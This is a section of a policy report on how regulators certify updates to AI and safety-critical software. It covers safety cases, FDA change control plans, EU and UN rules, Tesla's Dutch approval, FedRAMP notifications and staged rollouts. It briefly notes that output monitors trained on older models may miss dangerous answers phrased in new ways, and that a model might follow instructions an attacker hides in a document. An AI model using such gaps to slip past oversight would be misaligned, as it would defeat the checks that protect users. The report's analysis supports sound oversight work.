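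In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed a similar idea for frontier AI, called dynamic safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a partly automated system for revising a safety case over time. It links claims to live measurements, called safety performance indicators, so that a developer can see when a claim may no longer be true. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated it on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities, which shows how the method would work but not how well it would catch a bad update.

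An indicator of this kind measures whether a claim still holds, not just average performance. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that detects people near machinery. Its average accuracy may be good, but if it misses a person in five successive video frames, the indicator signals that the safety argument may have failed. This could catch a problem before an accident, but only once the system is in use.

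Later work on AI safety cases also tries to define when a case stops applying. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that a safety case state the model version it covers and the events that require reassessment, including model updates, jumps in capability and wider deployment. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) propose that auditors keep checking whether a case holds and revoke the certification if new evidence invalidates it. They also suggest dividing an AI deployment into subsystems, assessing each one and then assessing how they interact, much as in modular certification.

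Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for frontier AI concentrate too much on tests at deployment. In other industries, a safety case starts with the first design decisions and continues until the product is retired. Their criticism is especially relevant to models that change often, because a new version can invalidate test results from the old one. Records of how the developer chose its data and training methods might stay useful longer, if the developer still works the same way.

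### The premises behind reuse

Incremental certification assumes that engineers can trace the effects of a change, that components are isolated from each other, and that the tests cover the affected behaviour. These assumptions hold fairly well for conventional safety-critical software.

Engineers can trace effects through conventional code because programmers write most of the connections explicitly, so a tool can, for example, list every function that reads a particular variable. It is harder to trace an edit to a hazard that nobody has written down. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check software against its safety requirements. They attribute the failures to requirements that did not address every hazard, such as the risk of one faulty sensor in the Boeing 737 MAX. They wrote this before the L104 incident on the A320,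 and it is unclear whether that incident fits the pattern because its cause is not yet fully public.

An aircraft computer can isolate programs by giving each one its own memory and processing time. But the programs may still affect each other through the aircraft they control. If one changes the aircraft's pitch, another that reads the pitch will respond, even though the two share no data or memory.

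Engineers can measure how much of the code the tests exercise, and for the most critical software they also check coverage of individual decisions. Good coverage shows that the tests ran the code, but a test can run a faulty line without using the combination of inputs that exposes the fault.

### Why retraining breaks the trace

A neural network calculates its output using many numbers called weights, which training adjusts to reduce the network's errors on examples. Nobody writes a requirement for an individual weight, and one weight can contribute to many behaviours. Locherer and colleagues contrast this with conventional development, where engineers can link each requirement to a particular part of the system. In a neural network, engineers cannot separate the part responsible for one behaviour from the rest.

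Training a model to change its output for one input can also change its output for others, even if the model has only two weights. Suppose the model multiplies two input numbers by its weights and adds the results, and both weights are 1. Inputs A (1, 2) and B (2, 1) both give an output of 3. The developer trains the model to raise its output for A, which adds 0.2 to the first weight and 0.4 to the second. The output for A rises to 4.0, but the output for B also rises, to 3.8, although B was not in the training data. The output for a third input, (2, −1), stays at 1.

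The same thing happens in larger networks. If training takes a small step of size η to raise the output f for an input x, the output for another input x′ changes by approximately

η ∇f(x′) · ∇f(x)

∇f lists how sensitive the output is to each weight, and the dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. The output for x′ stays the same only if that sum is zero, as it is for (2, −1). Otherwise, the update also changes the output for an input the developer may never have considered.

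A developer can run a prompt on both versions of a model to see how an update changed the response, but this tests only that prompt. In conventional code, an engineer can trace an edit to the functions that depend on it. Developers have no comparable way to find which behaviours a changed weight affects. Lee and colleagues conclude that safety arguments based on tracing or on understanding each component cannot fully apply to large neural networks.

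Developers can freeze most of a model's weights and train only a small add-on. A reviewer then knows exactly which numbers changed, but the add-on usually helps process every prompt, so it could affect any behaviour. In experiments on fine-tuned language models, narrow training has sometimes had broad side effects.

Some changes to an AI product, such as a new billing page, remain traceable. But a model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, the documents it can search and the tools it can use, so changing any of these can have wide effects even if the weights stay the same. Lee and colleagues also point out that a company using another developer's model may not control when the model changes. Such a company could lose its baseline without changing anything itself.

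After retraining, reviewers have to treat every behaviour of the model as potentially affected. They can keep the list of hazards, the test questions and the evidence about conventional parts of the system, but they can't assume that the old test results still hold. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, warns that a successful adaptation does not show that the updated system is still safe.

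### What can replace the trace

Developers can instead test behaviour directly with a behavioural regression suite, running a fixed set of tests on both the old and new versions and comparing the results. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends doing this under both ordinary and stressful conditions, then using a shadow or canary deployment. In a shadow deployment, the new version runs alongside the old one without controlling anything, while in a canary deployment it handles a small part of the real work.

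A regression suite is better at finding harm than at ruling it out. If a new version passes 10,000 independent tests with no failures, a developer can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A service that handles 10 million requests a day could still have up to 3,000 failures a day. This limit holds only if the tests are a random sample of real use, but attackers deliberately look for unusual prompts.

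A developer can also restrict the conditions in which the system operates. A driverless shuttle that follows one route at low speed in daylight encounters fewer situations than a car that can go anywhere, so the same number of tests covers a larger share of them. But the shuttle must detect when it has left those conditions, and the National Academies committee warns that a detector that relies on machine learning will make mistakes of its own. Developers of general-purpose models have a further difficulty because they do not know all the uses their customers will find.

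Independent monitors come closest to restoring isolation. A conventional program could block any elevator command beyond a fixed limit, whichever version of a neural network issued it. The evidence that this monitor works would still hold after retraining, because it doesn't depend on the network's weights. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such monitors wherever engineers can give only weak assurance for a component. They found no mention of this approach in the corporate and national AI safety frameworks they examined in 2024, which relied on tests and on adjusting the model itself.

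A monitor of this kind needs a rule that a conventional program can check. An elevator limit is easy to define, but no simple rule can identify every answer that would help someone build a weapon. To detect such answers, developers often use a second neural network, which they have tested on the outputs of earlier models. If the new model phrases a dangerous answer in an unfamiliar way, this monitor may miss it. As with the pilot warning in the airspeed example, a change elsewhere affects the monitor even though the monitor itself is the same, so developers need to test it again with every new model.

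## Can future updates be approved in advance?

A company that retrains the AI model in a medical device has to test the new version and may also have to wait for a regulator to agree that the tests are good enough. If the company expects to retrain the model many times in much the same way, the regulator could agree to the tests and pass marks once, before any updates exist. The FDA does this through predetermined change control plans, which it approves with the product. Each plan lists future changes that the maker may introduce without a new application.

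### The ordinary U.S. routes

The route for a change depends partly on how the device reached the market. Most AI devices do so through a 510(k), a notification in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, called the predicate. Devices that sustain life or could cause serious harm usually need premarket approval (PMA), for which the maker must show directly that the device is safe and effective. A third route, De Novo, is for new types of low- and moderate-risk device that have no predicate. Once a device is on the market, the maker has these options for changing it:

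- Record the change. If the change could not significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the maker of a 510(k) device documents it in its own files. The maker of a PMA device can do this only if the change has no effect on either, and must also mention it in a periodic report to the FDA.
- Submit a new 510(k). The maker needs one for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. A shorter version, the Special 510(k), is for changes to the maker's own device that well-established methods can evaluate.
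- Submit a PMA supplement. Supplements come in several grades. For a minor change, the FDA and the maker can review the evidence together in a meeting. A 180-day supplement is for a significant change, for example to the design or software, and a panel-track supplement is for one that needs substantial clinical data.

These routes suit occasional changes better than repeated retraining. The FDA aims to decide most 510(k)s within 90 days, excluding the time makers spend answering its questions. A company that retrained its model every month would have about three newer versions before it got a decision on the first. It would also struggle to argue that an update only needs to be recorded, because retraining can affect any of the model's outputs. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that without change control plans, frequent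 updates could create bottlenecks and keep improvements from patients.

### What a plan contains

The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans for AI devices in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. The FDA published its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in 2024 and reissued it under the same title in August 2025. The later edition seems to have changed little of substance. *RA/QA News Roll* (The FDA Group, 2025) reports that the agency removed references to Biden-era AI policy. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a plan with the same three parts as before.

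The first part, the description of modifications, lists the changes. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. A plan might cover retraining the model to make it more accurate, accepting images from new equipment, or improving performance for a patient group for which the maker previously had too little data. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA will consider plans for devices that update themselves, but suggests that makers limit how far those updates can go. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

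The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the maker will carry out each change. It covers four subjects:

1. Data: where new data will come from, how experts will decide the correct answer for each case, and how the maker will keep test data away from the people training the model.
2. Retraining: which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a drop in accuracy.
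3. Performance tests: what the maker will measure, which statistical methods it will use, and what results the new version must achieve.
4. Update procedure: how the maker will install the update, tell users about it, monitor it in use and, if necessary, go back to the previous version.

The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change by comparing the changed device with the original. It also considers how the changes affect one another and what happens if the maker introduces all of them. The U.S. nuclear rule has no equivalent requirement.

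Once the FDA authorises the plan, it becomes part of the device, and the maker usually needs a new submission to change the plan. If the maker cannot fix problems the FDA finds in the plan, the FDA may authorise the device without the plan. If the maker departs from an authorised plan, the device would generally be "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, which lets the FDA seize it or seek a court order.

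The maker decides whether each update fits the plan and keeps the test results in its own records. If it later files a submission for a different change, it summarises the updates already made, but the FDA does not intend to review them again. The FDA therefore does most of its review before the first update, and an error in the plan could affect every later update.

The FDA has not examined those later versions, so a competitor cannot use them as a predicate. The competitor must compare its product with the version the FDA originally authorised, unless a later version has received its own clearance.

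### Adding a new X-ray machine

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. It moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue, because feeding a patient through a tube that ends in a lung can be fatal. Under its plan, the maker may retrain the model to catch more misplaced tubes and to support additional X-ray machines.

The FDA's example leaves out the numbers, so suppose the software catches 90 percent of misplaced tubes on the original machines. The plan lets the maker add a machine if it can be 95 percent confident that the software catches more than 87 percent on that machine. The maker retrains the model with images from a new machine and tests it on 400 other images of misplaced tubes from that machine. The new version catches 361, or just over 90 percent. The lower confidence limit is about 87.5 percent, so the new version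 passes. If the maker had tested only 100 images and the software had caught 90, the lower limit would have been about 84 percent, and the new version would have failed.

The plan also needs a limit on false alarms. Otherwise the maker could pass by flagging every image, which would catch every misplaced tube but leave the radiologist's queue in its original order.

The maker must also retest the model on the original machines, because training on images from the new machine may have made it worse at reading images from the old ones. The FDA recommends comparing each version with both the original device and the latest version. If the maker compared each version only with the latest one and allowed a loss of 3 percentage points each time, five updates could reduce the share of tubes detected from 90 to 75 percent. Comparing every version with the original as well would prevent this.

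If the new version fails, the maker records the failure and does not release that version. The maker may repeat the test if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a fault that mislabelled some of the images. The FDA has good reason to restrict repeats. A version that catches exactly 87 percent of tubes has about a 5 percent chance of passing any one test, but about a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. Reusing the same test images is also risky, because developers can gradually learn what works on them, and the FDA asks makers how they will prevent this.

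Now suppose the maker uses the same images to train the software to detect a collapsed lung. The plan does not mention collapsed lungs, so the maker needs a new submission even if the software detects them just as accurately.

A planned change can also fall outside the plan if the company carries it out in a way the plan doesn't describe. In another of the FDA's examples, a company's plan allows it to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings, but the company has to use a different method of deciding which answers are correct for the retraining. The FDA would require a new submission, because it agreed to the change only with the original method.

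### Use so far

Only a minority of new AI devices seem to have a change control plan. *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, counts 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised between April and June 2026. The records for 12 of them (14 percent) refer to a plan. The share among all authorised AI devices is probably lower, because many of them are older than the final guidance. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that there were already more than 1,247 by mid-2025.

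Makers also still use the ordinary routes for updates. Innolitics found 12 Special 510(k)s in the same quarter, for changes that included new model outputs and new patient populations. A plan often could not have covered these changes, because they may alter what the device is for.

The maker of Fibresolve, an AI system that helps diagnose a type of lung scarring, has used the device's plan to update it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the update. The new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly rules out). The developers made sure that no patient's data appeared in both the training and test sets, and checked that the new version was no worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

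The Fibresolve update shows that a maker can follow a plan through to a new version, but it is weak evidence about whether plans are safe in general. To find out, researchers would have to compare errors and patient harm in devices updated under plans with those in devices updated through ordinary submissions. Neither Innolitics' count nor the Fibresolve study makes that comparison, so the argument for plans still depends mainly on their design.

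### The European rules

In the EU, a notified body (a private organisation that assesses products under EU law) reviews significant changes to most medical devices. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that an update to an AI model may count as a significant change and require a new assessment. Because of the cost and paperwork, makers often sell devices whose model never changes. Such a model can become less accurate as patients, equipment and clinical practice change.

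In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising the device rules. The proposal would introduce predetermined change control plans, which makers would submit with their original applications, as in the United States. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a text before it becomes law.

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices. A system's provider (the company that puts it on the market) must have the system assessed again after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A change does not count if the provider defined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

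*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail this description needs. One company might write that it will "retrain the model on new hospital data", while another lists its data sources, tests and minimum results. If assessors accept the first description, the exemption could cover almost any retraining. "Substantial modification" also has no direct equivalent in the device rules, so a maker may have to classify the same update under two different tests.

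The rule also applies outside medicine, for instance to software that screens job applicants. In many of these other areas, providers assess their own software, so a company might make its planned changes without anyone outside checking them first. The FDA, by contrast, reviews every plan before a maker can use it.

### Changes that nobody planned

The main objection to these plans is that a maker can include only the changes it foresees. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that makers of innovative AI devices often cannot predict their changes when they apply. In an example from the FDA, a company retrains a hospital monitor to better detect when a patient becomes unstable, and discovers that the new model can also predict instability before it begins. This might be the device's most valuable improvement, but the company cannot advertise it without a new submission.

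A defender of the plans could reply that they are supposed to work this way. The FDA has never examined whether the monitor's predictions are reliable, or what doctors would do with a warning about a patient who still seems stable. The plan saves the FDA from reviewing routine retraining, which leaves it more time for unexpected cases like this one. The maker can also ask to add a new kind of change to its plan, and if the device is otherwise much the same, the FDA will focus its review on the revised plan.

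A maker can also write a plan without predicting each change in detail. In the FDA's example of software that examines skin lesions, the plan covers any smartphone or tablet whose camera meets a minimum specification, provided that the software performs well enough with it. The maker does not need to know which phones will exist in three years. But it could not switch to a heat-sensing camera under the plan, which does not include that technology.

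This reply is convincing for changes that the maker didn't foresee, but less so for side effects. A maker may retrain its model exactly as it promised and still alter some behaviour that nobody thought to test. The FDA and the maker of the feeding-tube software can limit this risk because the software does only one thing, and they can list the main types of patient, tube and machine. The more a model can do, the harder it is to write tests in advance that catch every harmful side effect.

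### The radiology petition

Harrison.ai, a company that makes radiology software, asked the FDA to go further and let some makers release new products without prior review. Its October 2025 petition covered four types of software, which detect or diagnose disease in medical images or alert doctors to urgent cases. According to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025), a maker with at least one 510(k) clearance for a related type of device would no longer need a separate clearance for each new product. It would instead have to monitor its products after release, train users and tell them how the software works.

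In its press release *Harrison.ai submits FDA petition to increase US access*, the company argued that the exemption would lower costs and give more patients access to AI tools. It estimated that the affected categories made up about 15 percent of the clearances on the FDA's list of AI devices. The exemption would also have let makers add new capabilities, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*.

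The Radiological Society of North America objected that the exemption would cover small changes to existing products and also entirely new ones, including those with new designs or sources of data. The American College of Radiology asked for conditions in case the FDA went ahead. AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition* reports that the College wanted the FDA to narrow the list of eligible makers and devices, and to see more clearly how exempted companies behaved.

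The FDA rejected the petition on 1 April 2026, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review. The law would have treated the petition as granted if the FDA had not responded within 180 days of receiving it, and less than three weeks of that period remained.

Carey describes the FDA's reasons in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The petition was based on the assumption that a company with one clearance knows how to develop and test the next product. The FDA replied that clearance shows only that one device met the standard. It had looked at every 510(k) cleared over several years in one category of radiology AI software, and had put all of them on hold at some point, partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many came from companies that already had an authorised product of this kind.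 These holds are strong evidence that an earlier clearance does not guarantee good testing, although a hold does not prove that a device was dangerous.

The petition also claimed that radiologists would easily notice if a change made the software worse. When the FDA considers an exemption, it asks whether users would detect a harmful change before it hurt anyone. The FDA pointed out that a radiologist often does not know the right answer when the software gives its own. If the software marks a suspicious area on a mammogram, for example, the doctor may need a biopsy to find out whether it is cancer. A radiologist could read hundreds of scans before noticing that false alarms had become more common.

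EASA also gives companies with good records more freedom, but Harrison.ai's proposal would have relied on as little as one clearance. It would also have let each maker judge the risks of its product and choose how to monitor it. The FDA objected that it would have no way to evaluate these monitoring plans. It suggested that makers instead use predetermined change control plans, which would let them make some of the same updates without a new 510(k), but only after the FDA had agreed to the tests.

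## Can a regulator approve the update process instead of each update?

A predetermined change control plan covers only changes that the maker can describe in advance. Regulators of cars and government cloud services have gone further with update-process approval. They check or set rules for how a maker produces and releases updates, and the maker then decides which updates need outside review. This spares the regulator from examining most updates, but a dangerous one can reach users without outside review if the maker misclassifies it.

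### Cars: UN Regulation 156

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates for cars. It came into force in January 2021 under a United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) agreement, through which countries adopt common vehicle rules and recognise one another's approvals. The regulation requires a carmaker to have a certificate for its software update management system, meaning its procedures for preparing, checking and delivering updates. The carmaker also needs a type approval showing that each type of vehicle can receive updates safely.

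The carmaker runs the system, classifies each update and keeps the records. A technical service, a testing organisation that works for the approval authority, can carry out the assessments and vehicle tests, so it is a local reviewer. The approval authority is the central reviewer and issues the certificate and the type approval. The UK's approval authority, the VCA, calls the assessment "audit based" in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. Carmakers submit their management systems, and VCA staff interview the people involved.

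UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), the Spanish edition of the regulation, limits the certificate to three years. The authority can check the system at any time and withdraw the certificate if the maker no longer meets the requirements. Someone also has to test a sample vehicle to confirm that the maker uses the measures it has documented. If the certificate expires, existing type approvals remain valid.

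The maker must check whether each update affects anything the authority has approved. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), the maker considers whether the approval file needs new information, whether the old test results still cover the vehicle, and whether a changed function affects the approval. The maker then records the update's purpose, the systems it may affect, confirmation that it passed its tests, and whether the maker sought approval for it.

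Suppose a carmaker replaces version 4.1 of its steering software with version 4.2 to remove a slight vibration in the wheel. UN Regulation 79 covers steering, so the software's identification number begins with "RX79", according to the testing company UL Solutions. If the old steering tests still cover the new version, the carmaker can release it under the same number. If version 4.2 also turns the car more sharply to keep it in its lane, the old tests may no longer apply. If they don't, the carmaker would have to ask the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one, and the number would change.

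An inspector can read this number through the car's diagnostic port to find out which approval covers the software. But the number changes only when an update leads to an extended or new approval. If the maker wrongly decides that version 4.2 has no effect on the steering approval, the number stays the same, and the inspector can't tell from it that anything is wrong.

An authority that approves a vehicle may also accept another authority's audit of the maker's update system. In March 2026 Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified a maker's update system and another had approved the vehicle, which caused problems with assessment and enforcement. GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises the dispute that followed. Germany proposed that a single authority should do both jobs. The UK objected that an update system covers a maker's whole organisation,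 so the change would have huge consequences for makers that use several authorities. Germany's worry is reasonable because, after approving a vehicle, an authority generally sees only the updates that the maker's system sends to it, and it may never have examined that system.

### Tesla's driver-assistance updates

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, has decided that an approved update process is not enough for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). This driver-assistance system steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. RDW approved the system in April 2026 after testing it for more than a year and a half on its own track and on public roads.

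RDW's head of type approvals told Reuters that the authority must check any software update to this system ahead of time (CNA, *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software*), so Tesla cannot rely on its own classification of updates. Tesla must also report safety-critical incidents and send RDW a performance report at least once a year, according to Electrek (2026).

On 3 November 2026, RDW announced that it had approved a set of changes by Tesla. Drivers can now let the car exceed the speed limit by at most 10 percent, down from 50, which lowers the maximum on a 130 km/h motorway from 195 km/h to 143. The setting also returns to zero each time the car starts. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that RDW checked how Tesla had made the changes and how the car then behaved, and found no undesirable effect on its driving. RDW considered the changes minor,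 so the original approval stayed valid. RDW informed the nine other countries that had accepted the Dutch approval.

The announcement came four weeks after Germany's transport minister said Tesla had agreed to the 10 percent limit. Tesla may have submitted the update earlier, but the review was probably still far shorter than the original one. A lower speed limit is also unusually easy to check, because a tester can choose a setting and see whether the car follows it. If Tesla retrained the network that recognises pedestrians, RDW would have much more to test.

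A later update made the system stricter about drivers who look away from the road. RDW also tested this update on its track and on public roads, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*.

### China and the United States

China requires carmakers to involve the government in more of their updates. In February 2025, its industry ministry and market regulator issued a joint notice on cars with driver assistance and over-the-air updates, described in *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission* by the law firm CMS. Carmakers must give technical details of both features when they apply to sell a car, according to Just Auto. They must also file their updates, and the ministry met nearly 60 representatives of carmakers and its own equipment centre in April 2025 to discuss the filing requirements, according to SMM.

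*China cracks down on 'Smart Driving' claims in Car Ads* (Nigam, 2025) reports that China requires government approval, not just a filing, before a maker sends out an update that changes how a car drives. China therefore separates updates by their effect on driving, while UN Regulation 156 separates them by their effect on an existing approval. The results will often be the same, but a new driving function that no regulation covers could need approval in China and only a record under the UN rule.

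The market regulator went further in a draft of August 2025. According to Yicai's *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control*, the draft would forbid makers from releasing an update without filing it or using one to conceal a defect. A maker could conceal a defect if, for example, it discovered that its cars sometimes brake late and quietly included the fix in a routine over-the-air update. Owners who skipped that update would keep the fault without knowing about it, and the regulator would lose evidence that could connect the fault to earlier crashes.

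In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them once they are on the road, so Tesla can release an update without prior approval. If the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration later finds a safety defect, it can press the maker to recall the cars, or order it to. In February 2023, for example, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because an earlier version of its Full Self-Driving software could go straight from a turn-only lane or roll through a stop sign. The remedy was another over-the-air update.

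A recall of this kind can be quick once everyone agrees on the defect, but by then the software has already been in use on public roads. UA.News, citing Electrek, reports that Tesla recently relaxed its reminders to inattentive drivers in the United States but made them stricter in the Netherlands. This doesn't show that the U.S. version is more dangerous, since the two versions differ in other ways, but no regulator tested the more permissive setting before U.S. drivers received it.

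### Cloud services: notice instead of permission

For cloud services, FedRAMP used to require two government decisions on each adaptive or transformative change. FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* describes the old process, in which the provider discussed the change with an official at the customer agency, wrote a request and hired an outside assessor. The official had to approve the request and the assessor's test plan before the provider could make the change. Afterward, the assessor tested the service and the official decided whether to accept the result. If the official rejected it, the provider had to reduce the risk or go back to the previous version.

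FedRAMP called this process a "devastating bottleneck" in its April 2025 draft, *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard*. It argued that an agency that accepts a cloud service should expect the provider to keep improving it, and that no single agency should block improvements other agencies could use.

The Consolidated Rules for 2026, launched on 24 June, replace most requests with notifications. The provider classifies each change, with adaptive as the default for significant ones, and FedRAMP sets these requirements for each type:

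| Type of change | Example | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification class | Moving the service to a different class | New assessment, outside the notification rules | Depends on that assessment |
| Routine | Regular patches to an operating system | No notice | No notice |
| Transformative | A new AI capability that handles federal data in a new way | Initial plans at least 30 business days before starting, final plans at least 10 | Notice within 5 business days of finishing, and again within 5 of completing verification; updated user documents within 30 of finishing |
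| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service | No notice | Notice within 10 business days of finishing, including any new risks |
| Emergency | Any significant change needed during an incident | No notice | Notice, all the usual documents and an appropriate assessment, with no fixed number of days |

In the AI examples, the category of a change depends mainly on what happens to the government's data. Suppose an agency uses a cloud service that summarises its documents. If the provider adds a newer model without exposing the documents to any new service, the change is adaptive, and staff could use the model for two weeks before the agency receives a notice. If the provider instead sends the documents to another company's model, or trains a model on them, the change is transformative and the provider must notify the agency at least six weeks ahead.

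These examples fit a programme whose main purpose is to protect government data, but they barely cover how the new model behaves. It might invent more facts in its summaries, or be more likely to follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document, even though the documents never leave the approved service. FedRAMP's test for a transformative change includes whether the change alters the service's risk profile, so a careful provider could put such a model in the higher class. But the listed example makes it easy to choose the lower one.

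Under the 2025 draft, a provider could not make a transformative change unless an independent assessor agreed to it. Under the final rules, the provider should bring in an assessor beforehand only if some security decisions need human validation, and the assessor has no veto. An agency can raise objections during the notice period or stop using the service, but it can't make the provider wait unless a separate agreement allows it to.

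The emergency rule lets a provider respond to an attack immediately. This is sensible because giving six weeks' notice of a security fix would leave the service exposed and might tell attackers where to look. However, the provider decides whether there is an emergency, so FedRAMP has to review that decision later.

### Staged rollout

When nobody outside the company examines an update before release, the company can still limit the damage from a faulty one through a staged rollout. It gives the update to a small group of users first and compares their results with those of users on the old version. If the results stay within limits chosen in advance, the company gives the update to a larger group; otherwise it stops and restores the old version. Tesla began its Dutch release with a small group from its early-access programme, according to TeslaMagz's *Tesla begins first European FSD rollout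 in the Netherlands after RDW approval*.

The Netherlands has around 100,000 Teslas of the two models eligible for the system. Suppose Tesla sends an update to 1,000 of them, and that about one car in 100 normally brakes hard for no reason in a given week. Tesla would expect ten such events among those cars in a week and might decide to stop the rollout if it sees 20. If the update doesn't affect the braking, the chance of reaching 20 in a week is less than 1 percent. If the update makes the problem two and a half times as common, there is about an 87 percent chance that the rollout will stop after a week, with 99 percent of the cars still on the old version.

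The limit has to be set before the results are known. Otherwise, a team under pressure to release the update could attribute 22 events to the weather and continue. FedRAMP's 2025 draft advised providers to delay or reverse a change if the added risk exceeded thresholds they had already documented. The final notification rules contain no such advice.

Staged rollout is good at catching harm that is frequent, quick to appear and easy to measure, such as crashes, slow responses and failed installations. In the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, a faulty update disabled millions of Windows computers almost at once. Releasing it to a small group first would very probably have revealed the problem.

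A small trial is much worse at catching rare harm than common harm. Suppose an update causes one serious crash a week for every 100,000 cars. If Tesla watches 1,000 cars for four weeks, there is only a 4 percent chance that any of them will have such a crash. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing one, it would have to watch those cars for almost six years. On all 100,000 cars, the same fault would probably show up within three weeks, but by then every driver would be exposed to it. EASA grounded thousands of aircraft after a single reported event, so the weakness in the A320's L104 software may have caused failures too rarely for a small trial to reveal it.

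Going back to the old version doesn't undo every harm. If an AI model leaks an agency's documents, the cloud provider can't retrieve them by withdrawing the model. A rollout in July also doesn't show how a car handles ice, and an attacker who finds a weakness during a small release may wait for the full release to exploit it. The first users may also be unrepresentative. Drivers who volunteer for early software probably know its limits better than most, and may correct mistakes that others would miss.

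UN Regulation 156 addresses a narrower problem, an installation that fails partway through. UL Solutions explains that the manufacturer must then be able to restore the previous state. This protects a driver from a car that won't start, but not from an update that installs correctly and makes the car steer badly.

### What the regulator relies on instead

When a regulator approves the update process, the maker classifies each update and so decides much of what a reviewer would otherwise decide. If a cloud provider classifies a transformative change as adaptive, its customers lose six weeks' notice. If a carmaker decides that an update doesn't affect an approved system, it doesn't have to seek approval. An audit can confirm that the company has a procedure for classifying updates, but the company can follow a good procedure and still misclassify one.

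Records let an auditor find such mistakes later. Cloud providers must keep auditable records of how they evaluated each potential significant change, give them to FedRAMP on request, and keep 12 months of notices available in machine-readable form. An auditor could search these notices for providers that never report a transformative change. But routine changes generate no notices, so FedRAMP would have to request the evaluation records to find a change that a provider had wrongly called routine. FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) also describes a shift in assessors' work towards verifying processes and outcomes, and away from reviewing static documents alone.

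The regulator also needs a credible penalty. FedRAMP can put a provider on a corrective action plan and make it seek advance approval again. This sanction is well designed because it removes the freedom the provider misused while leaving the service running. A vehicle authority can withdraw the certificate for a maker's update system, but may hesitate when drivers still need its safety fixes. Neither penalty helps people already harmed by a bad update.

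Approving the process instead of each update is most attractive when updates are frequent, their effects are easy to trace, and users can go back to the old version without lasting damage. Most changes to a cloud service meet these conditions. RDW insists on checking every update to Tesla's system, which suggests that software that drives a car doesn't meet them, at least while the system is new.

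### Results so far

The figures from the Dutch approval are hard to interpret. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Dutch RDW goes fully transparent on its Tesla FSD Supervised approval process* that by June RDW had counted 24 million kilometres with no relevant incidents. By December RDW had still recorded no incidents that required it to intervene, according to NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026).

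This is reassuring about common dangers but is almost no evidence about the risk of death. Very roughly, one person dies on Dutch roads for every 200 million kilometres driven, so even a system no better than the average driver would most likely have gone 24 million kilometres without a death.

The evidence behind the original approval is also disputed. Tesla had given RDW its published safety statistics, which independent researchers told Reuters amounted to misleading marketing, according to NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026). RDW denied that Tesla had misled it, and its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* says it also collected its own data. Alvarez reports that RDW's experts independently reran Tesla's statistical analysis. This strongly answers the charge that RDW took Tesla's figures on trust. But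 because RDW did so much work itself, a good safety record for this system would not be evidence that an approved update process is enough without such work.

In China, automakers recalled 2.56 million vehicles over driver-assistance problems in 2024, 23 percent of all vehicles recalled that year, according to China Daily's *China stepping up strategic push into smart mobility*. Those recalls help explain why the government wanted more control over updates, but they came before the 2025 notice, so they can't show whether it worked.

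FedRAMP's new rules are too recent to judge. Providers could adopt them from July 2026, but those with existing certificates don't have to follow them until 2027, and some have a grace period until June of that year. The published rules don't include figures on how much time notifications save or how often providers choose the wrong category. FedRAMP could estimate how often providers miscategorize changes from records it already requires. Specialists would reclassify a random sample of changes without seeing the provider's choice, and FedRAMP would count how often the two differ. Vehicle authorities could do the same with the records that carmakers keep under UN Regulation 156.

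## What happens when reviewers cannot keep up?

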